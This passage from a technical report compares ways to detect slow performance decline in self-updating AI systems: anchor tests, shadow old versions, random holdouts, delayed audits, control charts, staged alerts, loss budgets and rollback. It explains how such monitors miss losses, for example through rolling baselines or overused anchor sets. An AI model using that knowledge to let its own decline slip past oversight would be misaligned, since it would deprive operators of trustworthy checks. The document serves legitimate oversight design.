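Leakage can also happen without copying. Ariq and Shahid (2026), in *Certified Behavioral Retention for Continual Adaptation with Held-Out Anchors*, point out that every decision to accept or reject an update reveals something about the anchors. Suppose a developer tries 20 equally good updates on the same 500 anchor questions and keeps the best scorer. If each update changes the result on 4% of the questions, the winner will look about 1.7 points better than the current version by luck alone. That would hide more than eight weeks of decline in the system that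 loses 0.2 points a week. Operators can guard against this by keeping a second anchor set that they never use to choose updates.

Ariq and Shahid also measured the drawbacks of a strict anchor test. Their method limits how much an update may change the probabilities the model gives to each possible output on any anchor. If an update exceeds the limit, the method blends the old and new weights until the change is small enough. They tested it on a model that recognises activities such as walking from smartphone sensors, updating the model on one group of people after another.

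| Method | Final accuracy | Average loss on groups from its best level |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every update | 93.0% | 1.0 points |
| Anchor test | 88.5% | 0.0 points |
| Never update | 84.4% | 0.0 points |

The anchor test prevented a one-point loss but also prevented more than half of the accuracy gain that the updates would have produced, partly because it limits all change, including improvements. The model was very simple, so the share of the gain lost may be different for a language model.

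Designs also differ in how finely they compare results. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) replays its whole test collection, because losses can emerge as updates accumulate, and reports a failure if any case gets worse by a set amount. Gains on some tasks therefore can't hide losses on others, but noisy grading can trigger false failures. With 500 cases and a 1% chance of a spurious drop in each, a replay would produce about five false failures on average. *ESCROW* (2026) instead requires the pass rate in each task category to stay close to the original version's, which averages out some of the noise but can hide a loss within a category.

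Anchor sets also become outdated as users start asking about new things. Operators can add questions gradually and run both the original and current versions of the system on them. If they replace the whole set at once, they can't tell whether a lower score comes from a worse system or harder questions.

### Old versions that keep running

Operators can run an old version on the same fresh tasks as the current one without showing its answers to users. Harder weeks tend to lower both scores, so comparing them removes much of the noise. If the two versions get different results on 4% of 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference is 0.89 points, compared with 1.34 points for a single score. By the rough formula for steady drift, this cuts the delay in detecting a loss of 0.2 points a week from 12 weeks to 9.

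Comparing a new version with the old one requires running every test a second time and preserving the old version's tools and memory along with its weights. Meta already makes this kind of comparison routinely for ordinary software. *Learning to Learn to Predict Performance Regressions in Production at Meta* (2022) describes ServiceLab, a system that replays past user traffic to compare software with and without a suspect change.

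An old version can also become a misleading reference because, as with the Yelp reviews, it may do worse as the world changes. A declining successor can then look like an improvement, so operators also need the old version's original score.

The tasks can be biased too. If users stop asking technical questions because the live system answers them badly, the weekly test will include few technical questions for either version. A fixed quota for each type of question prevents this.

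### Random holdouts

A *random holdout* is a randomly chosen group of people for whom the system makes no decisions, so their records show what happens without its influence. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. Doctors use a risk score to decide who should take aspirin to lower their risk. A model retrained on those patients' records will underestimate the risk, because aspirin prevented some of the cases it would have learned from.

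With a holdout, some patients get no score, and their doctors follow the best practice available without one. The next model trains only on these patients. Training on patients who received a score but no aspirin would not be enough, because the score helped determine which patients went without aspirin.

Less accurate use of aspirin puts the holdout patients at higher risk. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that the alternatives harm the whole population, because an outdated or biased score leads to worse treatment. They prove that, under their assumptions, the total cost of a well-sized holdout grows no faster than the population to the power 2/3. A population eight times larger would then have about four times the total cost, or half the cost per person. They demonstrate the method with calculations and simulations rather than in a working clinic.

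A holdout large enough for retraining may still be too small for monitoring. Suppose a complication affects 4% of patients without a score and 3% with one. Holding out 500 people would lead to about five extra complications. The standard error of the holdout's complication rate would be 0.88 percentage points, nearly as large as the score's one-point benefit, so the hospital could not tell whether that benefit had halved. Reducing the error to 0.25 points would require holding out about 6,100 people, which would lead to about 61 extra complications.

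Holdouts are easier to justify when the system's decisions matter less. A video service can withhold personalized recommendations from 1% of users without putting anyone in danger. The holdout group must also stay free of the system's influence. The comparison group in the Netflix experiment was still influenced, because its recommender had also learned from years of earlier recommendations.

### Delayed audits

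In a *delayed audit*, operators draw a random sample of the system's decisions and later obtain the true answers, for example from expert reviewers or patients' records. This measures performance directly, but waiting for the answers delays detection. If they take eight weeks to arrive, a chart that would have alerted in week 10 alerts in week 18. If performance falls by 0.2 points a week, the loss by the time of the alert rises from 2.0 points to 3.6.

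Guan and colleagues describe a study of four models for predicting deaths in hospital, based on 1.83 million records from Maryland. The models stayed effective for more than a year and then gradually declined. Ordinary validation before use predicted poorly how long they would last. The study shows that true outcomes can reveal a slow decline, but because it looked back at completed records, it doesn't show how quickly a live audit would have detected the decline.

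An audit is unreliable if the true answers exist only for cases that the system selected. A bank, for example, sees repayment only on the loans it approved. It could approve a small random share of the applications it would normally refuse, which combines an audit with a holdout. The cost is the money lost on bad loans.

### Four designs on the weekly example

The table compares four designs that use the same 500 fresh, correctly graded tasks each week. The successive-version test alerts when the score drops by more than three standard errors from one week to the next. The fixed floor alerts below 85%. The Shewhart chart alerts below 86%, which is three standard deviations under a frozen reference of 90%. The CUSUM uses the same reference, with an allowance of 0.5 standard deviations and a limit of 4.5, which gives it about as many false alarms as the Shewhart chart.

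These figures come from approximate calculations, not experiments. They assume that the operators know the reference exactly and that the noise is independent from week to week. A loss counts as detected in the first week by which an alert is more likely than not to have occurred.

| Design | False alarms per year | Detection when losing 0.2 points a week | Loss by then | Detection when losing 0.02 points a week | Loss by then |
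|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successive-version test | 0.07 | more than 5 years | more than 50 points | more than 9 years | about 10 points |
| Fixed floor of 85% | 0.01 | 18 weeks | 3.6 points | about 110 weeks | 2.2 points |
| Shewhart chart | 0.09 | 14 weeks | 2.8 points | about 70 weeks | 1.4 points |
| CUSUM | 0.09 | 10 weeks | 2.0 points | about 45 weeks | 0.9 points |

Loosening the limit doesn't fix the successive-version test, because operators could learn almost nothing from the resulting alerts. At the usual 5% significance level, the test would give an alert about every 20 weeks for a healthy system and every 16 weeks for one losing 0.2 points a week.

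The other three designs detect the faster decline within months because they all measure from a fixed point. The floor is slowest mainly because its limit is lower, which also gives it the fewest false alarms. For a system that handles 10,000 tasks a week, the faster decline would cause about 3,200 extra failures before the floor gave an alert and about 1,000 before the CUSUM did. With the slower decline, the figures would be about 12,000 and 2,000.

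If operators can make only one improvement, they should replace a rolling reference with a frozen one. The next priority is switching from a Shewhart chart to a CUSUM chart, which requires no extra data.

### Checking an alert before it reaches a person

In a *staged response*, a sensitive screening test runs continuously, and its alerts trigger a more precise confirmation test. Only confirmed results reach a person, so the screening test can give many false alarms without using up anyone's attention.

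Suppose the screening test triggers an alert whenever the weekly score falls below 88%. A healthy system triggers about 3.2 alerts a year. After each alert, software draws 2,000 fresh tasks and notifies a person only if the system's score on those tasks is below 88.5%. A healthy system has about a 1.3% chance of scoring that low, so people receive a false alarm about once every 25 years.

If the system loses 0.2 points a week, a confirmed alert becomes more likely than not by week 9, slightly sooner than with the CUSUM. At 0.02 points a week, this takes about 50 weeks, slightly longer than with the CUSUM, because the screening test does not carry over evidence from earlier tests. Operators who are mainly worried about very slow losses could use a sensitive CUSUM for screening instead.

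Testing a healthy system this way takes about 6,500 graded tasks a year beyond the usual 26,000. Spreading them evenly would enlarge each weekly test only from 500 tasks to 625 and reduce its noise by about a tenth. They are more useful when operators save them for weeks that look suspicious.

The confirmation test needs fresh data because a healthy system fails the screening test only when its sample happens to score low. In weeks when a healthy system scores below 88%, its score averages about 87.3%. Grading the same answers again would confirm the false alarm every time. If the operators added the 500 screening tasks to the 2,000 new ones and set the limit as though all 2,500 were a fair sample, the chance of a false confirmation would rise from about 1.3% to 7%.

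An unconfirmed alert still contains some information, so operators should log it and leave the reference unchanged. A healthy system would produce ten or more screening alerts in only about one year in 500, so a year with that many deserves a review even if none were confirmed.

Yu, Wang and Príncipe (2018), in *Request-and-Reverify*, built a staged detector for classifiers when true labels are expensive. One version monitors the classifier's uncertainty, which needs no labels, and requests labels only after that uncertainty changes. On seven of eight artificial streams, it needed labels for 13% to 35% of the records. On a stream of messages with changing user interests, it found every change using 31% of the labels, while the Drift Detection Method (DDM) found three quarters of the changes using all the labels.

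In the eighth stream, the correct answers changed but the inputs did not, so the screening test never gave an alert and the detector never requested a label. DDM, which always had the labels, detected these changes well. A confirmation test can remove false alarms but can't recover a loss that the screening test missed, so a staged design also needs some audits at fixed times. All the changes in the artificial streams were abrupt, so the detector's performance on gradual loss is unknown.

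The best-documented staged system in regular use monitors software's use of computing resources rather than AI quality. *FBDetect* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta uses it to search about 800,000 measurements for small increases. In one month, a single large service produced 3.96 million apparent sudden shifts. Checking whether each shift persisted removed 99.7% of them. Further filters removed seasonal patterns, duplicates and cases where engineers had only moved code. The remaining shifts, together with results from a separate search for gradual changes, produced 217 reports for people to read.

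Developers gave a clear verdict on only 70 of these alerts: 49 were real and 21 were false alarms. The low number of alerts did not appear to be the result of missing serious problems. The service had four performance incidents in 2023. FBDetect caught two of them, but developers did not act in time. Of the other two, one involved a measurement that nobody had connected to FBDetect, and the other was outside its scope. Even a well-filtered alert therefore needs someone responsible for responding by a set date.

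FBDetect would be less suited to detecting a loss that develops over a year, because the baseline it compares new data against also moves forward in time. The settings that Yoon and colleagues list compare data over at most 25 days.

### A budget for cumulative loss

A *cumulative loss budget* sets the total loss that a system may accumulate before people must review it. Operators keep a running total of the estimated loss from each update, subtracting any gains. When the total reaches the limit, they review the system even if every update passed its test.

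Suppose the limit on total loss is 2 points, and the operators compare each weekly update with its predecessor on 4,400 cases, with a standard error of 0.30 points. An update that loses 0.2 points is well within the noise and will rarely fail a test. But if every update loses that much, the sum of the weekly estimates will reach the limit in about ten weeks.

The errors in the weekly estimates also add up, so even in a healthy system the account would have roughly a one in three chance of reaching 2 points within a year. The review should therefore begin by comparing the current version directly with the original on fresh cases. If the two get different results on 8% of 4,400 cases, the standard error of that comparison is 0.43 points, compared with 0.95 points for the sum of ten weekly estimates. If the direct comparison shows no loss, the operators can correct the account without changing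 the reference.

Adding up what each test *permits* gives a much looser limit than measuring the total directly. Ariq and Shahid derive a bound on how much a system's average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, can change over a series of updates. For decisions that take a single step, the bound is

total change ≤ √(κ₁/2) + √(κ₂/2) + …,

where κ is the largest permitted change in the output probabilities at each update. With their setting of κ = 0.05, and assuming that the limit holds for every input, each update adds 0.158. After seven updates the sum passes 1, so the bound no longer rules out even a complete collapse. They recommend tracking a cumulative budget and periodically comparing the system with a stable reference.

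Other methods set an error budget instead, as the BAC policy does for medical software. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) limits the sum of the risks over a whole run of updates. *SGM* (2025) also shares an error budget across successive changes, but notes that the severity of errors matters as well as their probability. One accepted mistake might lower the score by a tenth of a point or by ten points, so operators also need to limit the size of the loss.

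### What AI laboratories have reported

AI companies have published more about the problems their monitoring missed than about how well their new detection designs work. The Decoder reported that Anthropic planned more sensitive tests after the three bugs of 2025. The following spring, Anthropic's tests still initially failed to reproduce problems that users had noticed in Claude Code.

According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic promised after that second episode to run broader tests for every change to the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives), release changes gradually, and add *soak periods*, in which a new version runs for a set time before it reaches more users. It also promised that more employees would use exactly the same version as the public, because some had been using different versions and had not encountered the bugs.

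A gradual release keeps an old version running beside the new one, usually for only days or weeks. That helps catch a bad update, but to catch a slow decline, the company would have to keep comparing the two versions long after the release was complete.

### When rollback works

The simplest response to a confirmed loss is to pause updates, which stops a self-updating system from doing more damage while people look for the cause. They can then consider a *rollback*, which restores an earlier version.

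Rollback works well when the fault lies entirely in something the operators can replace. In August 2025, a change to the software that runs Anthropic's models made Claude Opus 4.1 worse for 56.5 hours. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes Anthropic as saying it had rolled the change back. In April 2026, Anthropic removed an instruction to keep answers short, four days after adding it. Neither change had altered the data the system would learn from next.

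Agents are harder to restore because they store what they learn in several places. According to *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a rollback has to restore the visible memory or code, along with search indexes, links to other software and any settings derived from the bad update. If an agent used a bad memory to write three new skills, deleting the memory leaves the skills in place.

Rolling back one component can also disrupt another that has since adapted to the updated version. Darbari and colleagues propose measuring this kind of interference by evaluating one component with and without another's update and taking the difference between the two results. Operators could run the same test before a rollback.

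The world may also have changed since the old version last worked. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested rollback in robot-like agents that had problems such as noisy sensors or delayed movements after an upgrade. Rollback succeeded in 79.6% of attempts and unsafe behaviour stayed low afterwards, but the agents only partly regained their ability to complete tasks, as one would expect if the sensors were still noisy.

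Rollback fails most clearly when the restored system learns from data that its successor distorted. In the policing example where patrols follow the crimes discovered the previous month, a slightly higher crime rate in area B gives it 76% of patrols after a year. If the department then reinstalls the original program but gives it the latest month's records, area B will get about 78% of patrols the next month, the same share as without the rollback. If the department instead divides patrols evenly for a month and uses only the crimes discovered in that month, B's share returns to 52.4%.

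Operators can prepare for a rollback by keeping dated copies of the training data and recording which model version influenced each record. They can then remove the affected records along with the faulty version, or collect new ones from a holdout. Some effects will remain. If a tutoring system has spent a year giving a student questions that were too easy, a rollback can correct its estimate of the student's ability but can't make up for the learning the student missed.
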